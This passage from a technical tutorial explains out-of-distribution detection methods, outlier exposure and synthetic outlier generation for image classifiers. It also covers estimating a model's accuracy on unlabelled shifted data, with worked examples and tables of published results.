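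A failure on these tests is more informative than a pass. A detector that accepts flat grey images is clearly faulty, but rejecting them is almost no evidence that it would reject an unfamiliar animal. Testing many similar inputs also adds little. For example, noise images of the same strength tend to get nearly the same score, so a thousand of them are hardly a better test than twenty.

### Generated near-OOD images

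Image generators can produce harder tests. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a pipeline that combines a multimodal language model with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The pipeline produces images that look like the familiar classes but lie just outside them, and uses them to fine-tune CLIP. A similar pipeline could produce a test set for Shah's apple-leaf classifier, with images of pear leaves or of apple leaves with a disease missing from the training data.

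A person has to check the generated images, since a generator asked for a pear leaf may produce an image indistinguishable from an apple leaf. Generated images may also share traces of the generator that real photographs lack, so the test needs images of the known classes made by the same generator, the same control needed for any OOD set from a different source. If apple is a known class and pear is not, a detector that rejects 80% of the generated pear leaves and 75% of the generated apple leaves is mostly responding to those traces.

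A detector that passes with this control can separate these particular classes in generated images, but real pear leaves may differ from the generated ones. If the detector fails on generated images that a person has confirmed as new classes, that is a good reason to collect a few real images of those classes and repeat the test.

### The outlier exposure loss

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on familiar inputs and, at the same time, on outliers that should make it uncertain. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. When confidence is the score, they minimise:

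average of −log p_y(x) + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log pₖ(x′)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on a familiar input x with correct class y. In the second term, x′ is an outlier and K is the number of classes. This term reaches its minimum, log K, when all classes get the same probability. The weight λ sets how much the second term contributes to the total loss.

Suppose a three-class network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to an outlier. The second term is then 2.03, compared with a minimum of 1.10. Its gradient with respect to each logit is pₖ − 1/K, or 0.57, −0.28 and −0.28, so a training step lowers the first logit and raises the others. The gradient is zero when all three probabilities are one third.

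The loss is lowest when the logits are equal, whatever their size. Logits of 9, 9 and 9 minimise it but still have an energy score of 10.1. A loss that directly lowers the energy score of outliers, as in Shah's experiment, is therefore better for a detector that uses energy.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich mostly fine-tuned networks already trained in the ordinary way, using ten epochs (passes through the data) for images. They chose λ = 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that accuracy barely changed. For CIFAR, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web pictures, after removing the CIFAR images. They used the version of FPR95 that counts false alarms on familiar inputs.

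| Familiar data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

Some of the gain carried over to inputs quite unlike the outliers used in training. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis and street-sign letters as out-of-distribution.

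### An extra "other" class

Another option is to add an "other" class, K + 1, label the outliers with it, and use one minus its probability as the OOD score. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural fix for a classifier with no "none of these" output, but they found that how well it works depends heavily on which outliers are used in training.

They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, and tested it on the 96 remaining classes. They also measured how similar each test class was to the training classes by comparing the class names in BERT, a language model. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. (Names are an imperfect guide to appearance. The mouse in CIFAR-100 is the animal, but its name may also be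 close to "keyboard".)

Two classes are a very narrow sample of everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine. Shah's "other" class detected cars, textures and flowers almost perfectly, but the two results are compatible because all of these are far from apple leaves. When all the outliers are that far away, the network can place the boundary of "other" so that a pear leaf falls on the apple side.

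### Outliers in feature space: VOS and NPOS

When no suitable outliers are at hand, the training procedure can invent them. The cheapest methods create feature vectors, not images. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which Du, Wang, Cai and Li introduced in 2022, takes these steps:

1. During training, keep a store of recent feature vectors for each class.
2. Compute each class's mean and one covariance matrix for all classes, as for the Mahalanobis distance.
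3. Draw many random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep only the least likely.
4. Pass these virtual outliers through the last layer and compute their energy.
5. Add a loss that trains the network to separate the energy of real features from that of virtual ones.

How far out these vectors lie depends on the number of features. With two independent features of variance 1, the least likely of 10,000 draws typically lies about 4.3 from the mean, while most draws lie within 2. With 512 features, as in a ResNet-18, a typical draw lies about 22.6 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 is only about 12% further out. The virtual outliers are therefore not very different from ordinary draws in high dimensions.

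The Gaussian can also be the wrong shape. Suppose one feature of the cat class clusters around −3 for cats lying down and 3 for cats standing up, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster. The fitted Gaussian peaks at 0, where there are no cats, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies near −12 or 12, so VOS would never put an outlier in the gap between the clusters.

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS) makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It selects training features whose k-th nearest neighbour is unusually far away, which suggests they lie at the edge of the data. It then draws random points around them and keeps those furthest from the training features. In the cat example, it could start from a feature at 1.8 and place an outlier at 1, inside the gap.

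### Outliers as images: Dream-OOD and ASCOOD

A virtual feature vector trains only the network layers that come after it, and it may not correspond to any possible image. Dream-OOD, which Du, Sun, Zhu and Li introduced in 2023, generates images instead. It first trains an image encoder so that the features of each class lie close to the text vector for the class name. It then samples vectors at the edge of each class, much as NPOS does, and gives them to a diffusion model in place of the class name. The resulting images should look somewhat like the class without belonging to it, and the classifier trains on them as outliers.

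Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers by damaging the training images themselves. An earlier version, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), objects that diffusion models need many steps and careful prompting, and that they depend on what the diffusion model already knows. Regmi's method, ASCOOD, works during training:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel.
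2. Find the pixels with the largest gradients, often the top 10%. These should cover the object more than the background.
3. Damage those pixels by adding a large multiple α of the gradient, or by shuffling them.
4. Train the network to classify the original image correctly and to give equal probabilities to the damaged one.

Adding the gradient raises the correct logit at first, but a large enough α destroys the object. The network may therefore be confident about an image that no longer shows its class, which makes the image a useful outlier. Subtracting the gradient also destroys the object but lowers the logit. In detecting aircraft types missing from the training data, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 0.898 and subtracting it gave 0.836.

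ASCOOD also standardises each feature vector to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. All feature vectors then have the same length, so the network cannot become more confident just by making them longer.

### How much the synthetic outliers help

Regmi also uses the false-alarm version of FPR95. Each row of the table compares ordinary training with ASCOOD, using the same score for both. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last two rows use NNGuide and Relation, two scores based on similarity to training features.

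| Familiar data | OOD data | Score | FPR95, ordinary → ASCOOD | Accuracy, ordinary → ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, house numbers, iSUN, Textures, Places365 | confidence | 29.9% → 9.2% | 95.1% → 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | the same five sets | confidence | 57.5% → 33.1% | 77.3% → 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | energy | 47.0% → 23.1% | 87.3% → 87.3% |
| Waterbirds | backgrounds without a bird | confidence | 60.4% → 24.1% | 93.7% → 93.6% |
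| CelebA hair colour | bald men | confidence | 56.0% → 49.6% | 96.7% → 96.6% |
| 90 aircraft types | 10 other types | NNGuide | 52.2% → 47.9% | 87.9% → 89.6% |
| 150 car models | 46 other models | Relation | 56.3% → 40.8% | 92.7% → 94.2% |

Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. About 90% of the training birds have the expected background, so a network can classify most of them correctly by recognising water. ASCOOD's training outliers for this dataset are images with a damaged bird and an intact background, and the OOD test images are backgrounds with no bird. One of ASCOOD's largest gains is therefore on test images that closely resemble its training outliers. Its gain on unfamiliar aircraft is much smaller.

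Regmi chose a different way of making synthetic samples for each dataset, such as shuffling pixels for CIFAR and adding noise for CelebA. These choices were also the ones that scored best in the test-set comparisons, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

On ImageNet-100, Regmi also compared ASCOOD with the other three generators. SSB-Hard is a near-OOD set. The last two rows are post-hoc scores on an ordinary network:

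| Method | FPR95, three sets above | AUROC, three sets above | AUROC, SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary training | 47.0% | 0.872 | 0.792 |
| VOS | 41.0% | 0.887 | 0.796 |
| Dream-OOD | 36.0% | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| ASCOOD | 23.1% | 0.940 | 0.817 |
| NPOS | 16.8% | 0.959 | 0.802 |
| fDBD | 25.4% | 0.940 | 0.820 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.3% | 0.880 | 0.837 |

NPOS was clearly the best on the first three sets but gained little on SSB-Hard. Dream-OOD had the opposite pattern, which fits its purpose of producing images that resemble the known classes. VOS hardly differed from the plain energy score on SSB-Hard or on the CIFAR benchmarks.

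fDBD and relative Mahalanobis, in the last two rows, need no retraining. fDBD matched ASCOOD's AUROC on the first three sets, and relative Mahalanobis had the highest AUROC in the table on SSB-Hard. A version of ASCOOD that trains on the outliers' energy, not shown in the table, scored slightly higher on SSB-Hard, at 0.839. It is therefore worth trying a few post-hoc scores before using synthetic outliers.

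### Too far or too close

Training on an outlier has almost no effect if the network's prediction for it is already nearly uniform, because the gradient pₖ − 1/K is then close to zero. Training on an outlier that is practically a valid input makes the network less confident on valid inputs. Suppose the same image appears equally often as a familiar input and as an outlier, with ten classes and λ = 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the correct class gets a probability of (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ), or 0.70. The network can still give the right label, but the valid image gets the same confidence score as the outlier.

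Regmi's tests on CelebA show both faults. Here the outliers are faces with random noise added, and "other pictures" are five sets of scenes, objects, species and textures:

| Strength of noise | AUROC, bald men | AUROC, other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.618 | 0.371 |
| 0.05 | 0.834 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.865 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.826 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.999 |

With the weakest noise, the outliers are almost identical to real faces, and the detector does worse than chance even on pictures without faces. Stronger noise fixes this, but above 0.1 the outliers become too easy to detect to help much with pictures of bald men. On CIFAR-10, noise of strength 0.01 did not cause this kind of harm, so a setting that is safe for one dataset may be too weak for another.

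The useful distance also changes during training. On Waterbirds, a fixed α of 10 gave an AUROC of 0.906 and a fixed α of 100 gave 0.969, while lowering α steadily from 300 to 30 gave 0.975. Early in training, the gradients don't indicate well where the bird is, so only a large change reliably destroys it. Later, smaller changes produce outliers that are harder to detect.

A builder can look for both faults by plotting the scores of held-out familiar inputs and synthetic outliers before and after a short training run. With invented numbers for the confidence score, and a mean confidence of 0.95 on familiar inputs beforehand, the patterns look like this:

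| Synthetic outliers | AUROC against familiar inputs, before | After | Mean confidence on familiar inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too far | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Useful | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Too close | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Marked by an artefact | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the synthetic outliers are too far from the familiar data, their scores hardly overlap with the familiar scores even at the start. If the outliers are too close, the two score distributions coincide and then move down together. The scores of a useful set of outliers overlap with the familiar scores at first, then separate from them while the familiar scores stay where they were.

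The problem in the last row is harder to recognise because it looks like a great success. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tried images distorted with noise as outliers, and the classifier quickly learned the noise pattern without getting any better at detecting new kinds of input. Detecting this problem requires a different set of outliers, preferably real ones, that was not used in training. Noise outliers did help in ASCOOD, where they brought the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 down to 8.6%, although on CIFAR-100 they did clearly worse than shuffled pixels. The two methods differ in too many ways to say why noise worked in one and not in the other.

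### The cost on valid but shifted images

Training with outliers may also make the classifier worse at its original task. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each. The outliers, given a weight of 0.5, came from TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet pictures. They measured accuracy on valid images that look different from the training data: CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, and pictures of the same classes from the STL-10 and CINIC-10 collections.

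Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10%, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues explain that the network learned to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs, including shifted images. The outliers came from ImageNet, as did STL-10 and much of CINIC-10. This may have made the loss worse by teaching the network to be uncertain about pictures in that style. But the shared source wouldn't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

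Detection improved on most of the new-class sets but not on MNIST. Regmi found a similar pattern using TinyImageNet as the source of outliers. Compared with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's confidence, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.991 on house numbers but lowered it from 0.926 to 0.864 on MNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.761 to 0.950. The inputs a detector learns to reject therefore depend on the familiar data as well as the outliers.

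The methods' designers reply that accuracy need not suffer. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich kept λ low enough to preserve accuracy and fine-tuned only briefly, whereas Li and colleagues trained with outliers for all 100 epochs. ASCOOD standardises the features to limit overconfidence, and its accuracy either rose or fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

Those accuracies were measured on ordinary test images, so they address only half of the objection. ASCOOD's recipe for CelebA trains the network to be uncertain about noisy faces, even though a face in a noisy photograph still has a hair colour. It is an open question whether the method would reject or mislabel such photographs.

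Before adopting a network trained with outliers, a builder can test it and the original network on the same labelled images with realistic noise, blur and lighting changes, and compare their accuracy and the share of images each detector accepts. If the new network does worse, the builder can add some of these images, with their correct labels, to the first term of the loss to train the network to recognise them. Repeating the comparison then requires a new set of shifted images.

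## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled, unfamiliar data

Measuring a model's accuracy on shifted images requires labels, and someone who has received thousands of scans from a new hospital may have none. The scores can still help, because one can estimate accuracy over a whole batch without identifying which answers are wrong.

The methods below use a trained classifier, a labelled validation set from the training distribution, and a batch of unlabelled new inputs. Most assume that the new inputs belong to the known classes. If 10% of a batch comes from new classes, accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however confident the classifier is.

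### Three estimates from confidence

Suppose a classifier has 92% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.95 on validation data, and a mean confidence of 0.84 on the new data.

The simplest method, average confidence, uses the classifier's mean confidence as the accuracy estimate, which here is 84%. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new data. But the classifier was already overconfident by 3 percentage points on familiar data, so 84% is probably too high.

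*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposed difference of confidences (DoC), which subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the validation accuracy. If validation accuracy is 92% and mean confidence falls from 95% on the validation data to 84% on the new data, the estimate is 92 − (95 − 84), or 81%. DoC corrects for the model's 3 points of overconfidence on familiar data but assumes that the gap stays the same on new data. If it grows to 10 points, the true accuracy is 74%.

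Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts inputs instead of averaging their confidences. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe these steps:

1. Measure the error rate on validation data, here 8%.
2. Find the threshold that puts the same share of validation inputs below it, here the 8th percentile of confidence.
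3. Count the share of new inputs below that threshold, and take it as the new error rate.

If 23% of the new inputs fall below the threshold, ATC predicts an accuracy of 77%. The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. The estimate is correct whenever the right answers below the threshold are as numerous as the wrong answers above it, as in the first row here:

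| 1,000 inputs | Below: right | Below: wrong | Above: right | Above: wrong | True accuracy | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 35 | 45 | 885 | 35 | 92% | 92% |
| New data, balance holds | 100 | 130 | 670 | 100 | 77% | 77% |
| New data, more confident errors | 100 | 130 | 640 | 130 | 74% | 77% |

Only labels can distinguish the last two rows, because the confidences could be the same in both.

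Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in a simple model with two features, one that determines the label and one that only correlates with it. If the classifier relies partly on the second feature, its accuracy changes as the correlation changes, but ATC still estimates it correctly with enough data. If the first feature's values shrink to a narrower range, the guarantee no longer holds and ATC overestimates accuracy.

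### How large the errors are

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet networks on natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming accuracy stayed at its validation level gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the accuracy estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, and plain DoC reduced it to 7.2.

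Adding a regression step to DoC reduced the error further, to 5.0. The regression uses labelled, artificially corrupted images to learn how far accuracy falls for each point of confidence lost. If accuracy typically falls by 1.5 points for each point of confidence lost, the estimate in the example becomes 92 − 1.5 × 11, or 75.5%.

The same study suggests that good results on artificial corruptions don't reliably carry over to natural shifts. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features, did as well as DoC on kinds of corruption absent from the regression data, with an error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, none of the feature-based distances, including the Fréchet distance, did better than plain average confidence.

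Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the earlier methods after temperature scaling on validation data. ATC here uses negative entropy instead of confidence. The errors are in percentage points, and "disagreement" is the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks give different answers, taken as the error rate:

| Familiar data and shift | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
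|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

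Living-17 and Nonliving-26 combine ImageNet classes into broader ones. In the "new subgroups" rows, the test images show kinds of animal or object that belong to a known broad class but were missing from training. ATC had the lowest error in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points could easily lead someone to deploy a model they would otherwise have rejected.

Average confidence depends heavily on calibration on familiar data. Its error on the natural ImageNet shifts was 6.0 points with temperature scaling and 18.1 without it. ATC's error without scaling was only 2.1 points, probably because ATC sets its own threshold on validation data and so depends less on the scale of the confidences.

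### Agreement between models

If two networks disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. On familiar data, the disagreement rate between networks trained with different random seeds can closely track their error rate. But the networks may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data, so an estimate based on disagreement alone can greatly overstate a model's accuracy.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more useful pattern. They compared how often pairs of networks agreed on familiar data with how often they agreed on shifted data. On many shifts, the pairs fell close to a straight line. The networks' accuracies on the two datasets fell close to nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so it can supply the line for predicting accuracy:

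1. Collect several networks trained for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure the share of validation inputs and of new inputs on which they agree.
3. Convert each share p to its probit, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. This makes the relation closer to a straight line.
4. Fit a line with slope a and intercept b to the pairs.
5. Convert a network's validation accuracy to its probit, multiply by a, add b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

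CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of images collected to reproduce CIFAR-10. Its agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A validation accuracy of 92% has a probit of 1.405, and 0.857 × 1.405 − 0.205 is 0.999, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 84.1% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to real accuracies gives 83.3%, so the estimate is off by less than a percentage point.

This simple procedure is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data, and requires at least three networks. Baek and colleagues tested it with 50 ImageNet networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 networks for each of the other shifts below. R² measures how well the agreement line fits, with 1 a perfect fit, and the other figures are errors in percentage points:

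| New data | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

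The main advantage over ATC is a built-in check that needs no labels. If R² is low, the accuracies probably don't follow a line either. ALine-D still had the lowest error in the table's last two rows, although average confidence, which the table leaves out, did slightly better on the wildlife cameras, with an error of 4.5 points.

A high R² is weaker evidence than a low one. On CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction of CIFAR-10, both lines fit almost perfectly but have different slopes. For a network with 92% validation accuracy, the agreement line gives 83.0% and the accuracy line 78.6%. The match between the two lines has also been observed in neural networks but not proved, and it failed for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, even when their agreement followed a straight line.

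The networks also have to differ enough. Baek and colleagues got usable estimates without training 150 networks, by using checkpoints from a single training run. The errors were 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But large pretrained models usually need only light fine-tuning, which can leave the copies too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that starting the last layer from different random weights was the only way of varying the fine-tuning that reliably produced the line. Combining models pretrained on different datasets could also work.

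### Methods from 2026

Some newer methods keep the basic recipe but correct the confidences more carefully. MOVAL, from Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fits a separate correction for each class. Suppose a classifier behaves like this on validation data:

| Answer | Share of answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
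| Benign | 90% | 0.98 | 95% |
| Malignant | 10% | 0.70 | 85% |
| All | 100% | 0.952 | 94% |

The overall figures look well calibrated, but the classifier is overconfident about one answer and underconfident about the other. If half the answers on new data are "malignant" and each answer is as reliable as before, the true accuracy is 90%. Mean confidence falls to 0.84, so DoC predicts 82.8%. Correcting the confidence for each answer separately would give 90%.

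MOVAL also combines several scores, including entropy and energy, and estimates measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model finds. Sensitivity is useful because a model that calls every scan healthy can be close to 100% accurate if disease is rare enough. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL's reported estimation errors were 43% lower than those of earlier methods on real-world classification and over 50% lower on segmentation, where the model labels every pixel.

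Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a classifier's own outputs are a poor guide to its accuracy when the shift has biased them. Their method, FRAP, therefore also uses predictions from a second model, CLIP. CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly uniform, so FRAP first chooses a temperature that brings them close to the classifier's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving the more confident model more weight, and measures how well the classifier's probabilities match the average.

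For example, suppose the classifier assigns probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) to two classes. If CLIP assigns (0.8, 0.2), the average is about (0.75, 0.25), and the score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.60. If CLIP assigns (0.2, 0.8), the score falls to 0.47. FRAP then sets a threshold on validation data, much like ATC, and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs that score at or below it.

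FRAP improved only slightly on COTT, an earlier method based on how far one distribution must be moved to match another. FRAP's average error over 18 test settings was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT. It was best in only six settings, and replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised its error to 7.32. FRAP also needs a second model that can recognise the classes, which may be hard to find for specialised images.

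In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and Yin (2026) train MetaEvaluator on a pool of reference models so that it can assess unseen models without being retrained for each one. This is meant to reduce the work of assessing many newly released models.

For data other than ordinary photographs, average confidence is still mainly a baseline. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found average confidence more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than the POT method, whose errors mostly stayed below 10 points. POT uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, so a real change in how common the classes are could make its estimates wrong.

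### Generated samples as a test set

A generator can provide labelled inputs when no test set exists. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN on the classifier's training set to produce images of a requested class. They then generated a labelled set and used the classifier's accuracy on it to predict test accuracy.

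This predicts accuracy on ordinary test data, not on shifted data. It is still useful because a network may classify its training images almost perfectly, which makes training accuracy a poor guide to its accuracy on new images. For classifiers with a range of architectures, using the generated accuracy directly as the prediction gave an R² of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet.

In four of the six tasks it was tested on, the method also beat the top three entries from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues left out two other tasks, on photographs of flowers and pets, because the training sets were small and the class sizes uneven. Someone with training data like this might also lack a test set.

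This success is surprising because GANs often fail to reproduce the full variety of their training data. One partial explanation is that the generated images lay closer to the test images than the training images did in the features of well-trained classifiers. A classifier represents images it has trained on differently from new ones, and it seems to represent the generated images as it does new ones. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) considers the method practically useful but objects that it doesn't connect good generalisation to any property of the network.

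The idea is harder to apply to scans from a new hospital. A GAN trained on the old scans generates similar images, and a GAN trained on the new scans has no labels from which to learn what each class looks like there. If the new scans differ in a simple way, such as blur, a developer can apply the same change to labelled validation images and measure accuracy directly.

### Unfamiliar molecules

In drug discovery, a classifier may predict whether a molecule is active against a disease target, and the most interesting molecules are often unlike those already tested. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025) introduces an "unfamiliarity" score for such molecules. One model learns both to predict a molecule's properties and to reconstruct the molecule from the model's internal representation of it. The score is based on the reconstruction, because a model should be worse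 at reconstructing molecules unlike its training data. A higher score therefore means a less familiar molecule, the opposite of the scores in earlier sections.

Across more than 30 datasets of biological activity, unfamiliarity identified OOD molecules and reliably predicted classifier performance. Estimating accuracy from this score also requires labelled molecules. For example, a classifier might be right on 90% of labelled molecules with low unfamiliarity and 70% of those with high unfamiliarity. If 30% of a new batch has low unfamiliarity and 70% has high, the estimated accuracy is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%.

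This is a form of importance weighting, which gives more weight to the labelled examples that resemble the new data. It fails if the new molecules are more unfamiliar than any of the labelled ones, because then no labelled group matches them.

### Why no method works for every shift

Even unlimited unlabelled data doesn't determine accuracy. Suppose a classifier answers "ill" whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the training population, half the patients are ill, and a shadow appears on 90% of ill patients' scans and 20% of healthy patients'. The classifier's accuracy is 85%, and 55% of scans show a shadow. At a new hospital, 76% do. There are at least two plausible explanations:

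| What stayed the same | Patients who are ill | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of illness given a shadow, or given no shadow | 65% | 83.5% |
| The chance of a shadow given illness, or given health | 80% | 88.0% |

The first row is a covariate shift in the strict sense. The second is a label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. The scans are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the classifier, the old data and the new scans must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one of them. If the new hospital also defines "ill" differently, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

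Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label for every new input. Knowing those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as solving the classification problem.

Every estimator therefore relies on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. It adds that population changes and data-quality faults can occur together, while most work on these estimators assumes that the source of the change is known. A method that works under one kind of shift may also be untested under another. For example, *On the Interconnections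 of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that the estimator LEAP did well under label shift but had never been tested under covariate shift.

### Shifts that break the estimates

| Shift | What goes wrong | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | the classifier may be confident, but every answer is wrong | an OOD detector, and looking at a random sample |
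| New subgroups of known classes | confidence falls much less than accuracy | labels, especially for the subgroups |
| Inputs selected for fooling classifiers | most errors are confident | labels |
| A different mix of classes | one correction for all classes no longer fits | the mix of predicted classes, then labels |
| A new definition of a class | the inputs don't change, but the right answers do | the labelling instructions, then labels |
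| A data fault together with a new population | two changes may have opposite effects on confidence | fault checks on the raw inputs, then labels |
| Networks that share a mistake | they agree on wrong answers | more varied networks, then labels |

ImageNet-A is an extreme example of the third row. It consists of unaltered photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers fail on them. On this dataset, Guillory and colleagues found errors of 48 points for average confidence and 39 for DoC with regression. A deployed system could face similar data if people look for inputs that get past it.

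Comparing several estimates is an easy first check. In the worked example, they range from 77% to 84% depending on the method. But average confidence, DoC and ATC all use the same confidences, so they could agree closely even if the classifier makes confident mistakes.

Labelling a small random sample is the most direct check, and it needs no assumption about the shift. In *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), the number of fresh labels that suffices is proportional to ln(1/δ)/α², where α is the permitted error in the estimate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Halving α takes four times as many labels, but the number doesn't grow with the size of the model. For an accuracy near 80%, about 250 labels give a 95% margin of ±5 points, and about 1,000 give ±2.5 points.

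Suppose someone labels 200 random inputs from the new data in the worked example and finds that the classifier is right on 148. The estimated accuracy is 74%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 80%. That interval rules out the 84% from average confidence and casts doubt on the 81% from DoC, but the 77% from ATC remains possible.

Labelling only the inputs with the lowest confidence would make the classifier look worse than it is. To examine both ends of the confidence range, someone can label 100 inputs from each side of the ATC threshold and weight the accuracy on each side by its share of all inputs. If 77% of inputs are above the threshold, and the classifier gets 83 of the 100 labelled inputs right above it and 43 of the 100 below it, the estimate is 0.77 × 83 + 0.23 × 43, or about 74%. The unweighted average would be 63%.

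A larger AI model can label the data more cheaply than people can, but its mistakes affect the accuracy estimate. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) shows that using a language model as a judge gives no guarantee about the true error, and that the selected models fell further short of their target as the judge got worse. Measuring how often the judge is wrong on the new data requires a few human labels.

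The labelled sample can also improve later estimates. In the example, the classifier's overconfidence on the new data, estimated from the sample, is about 10 points instead of 3. For later batches from the same hospital, subtracting 10 points from the mean confidence is more reasonable than subtracting 3, at least until the scanner or the patients change again.

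## How the scores change during training and which checkpoint to keep

Checkpoints are versions of a classifier saved during training. Most builders keep the last or the most accurate one. But the scores used for detection keep changing after accuracy levels off, so two checkpoints with the same accuracy can differ a lot in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs.

### Why confidence keeps rising

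The cross-entropy loss for an example with correct class y is −log p_y. Once the network gives the right answer, multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1 lowers this loss without changing the answer. If the answer is wrong, the loss eventually rises instead:

| Logits | Confidence | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
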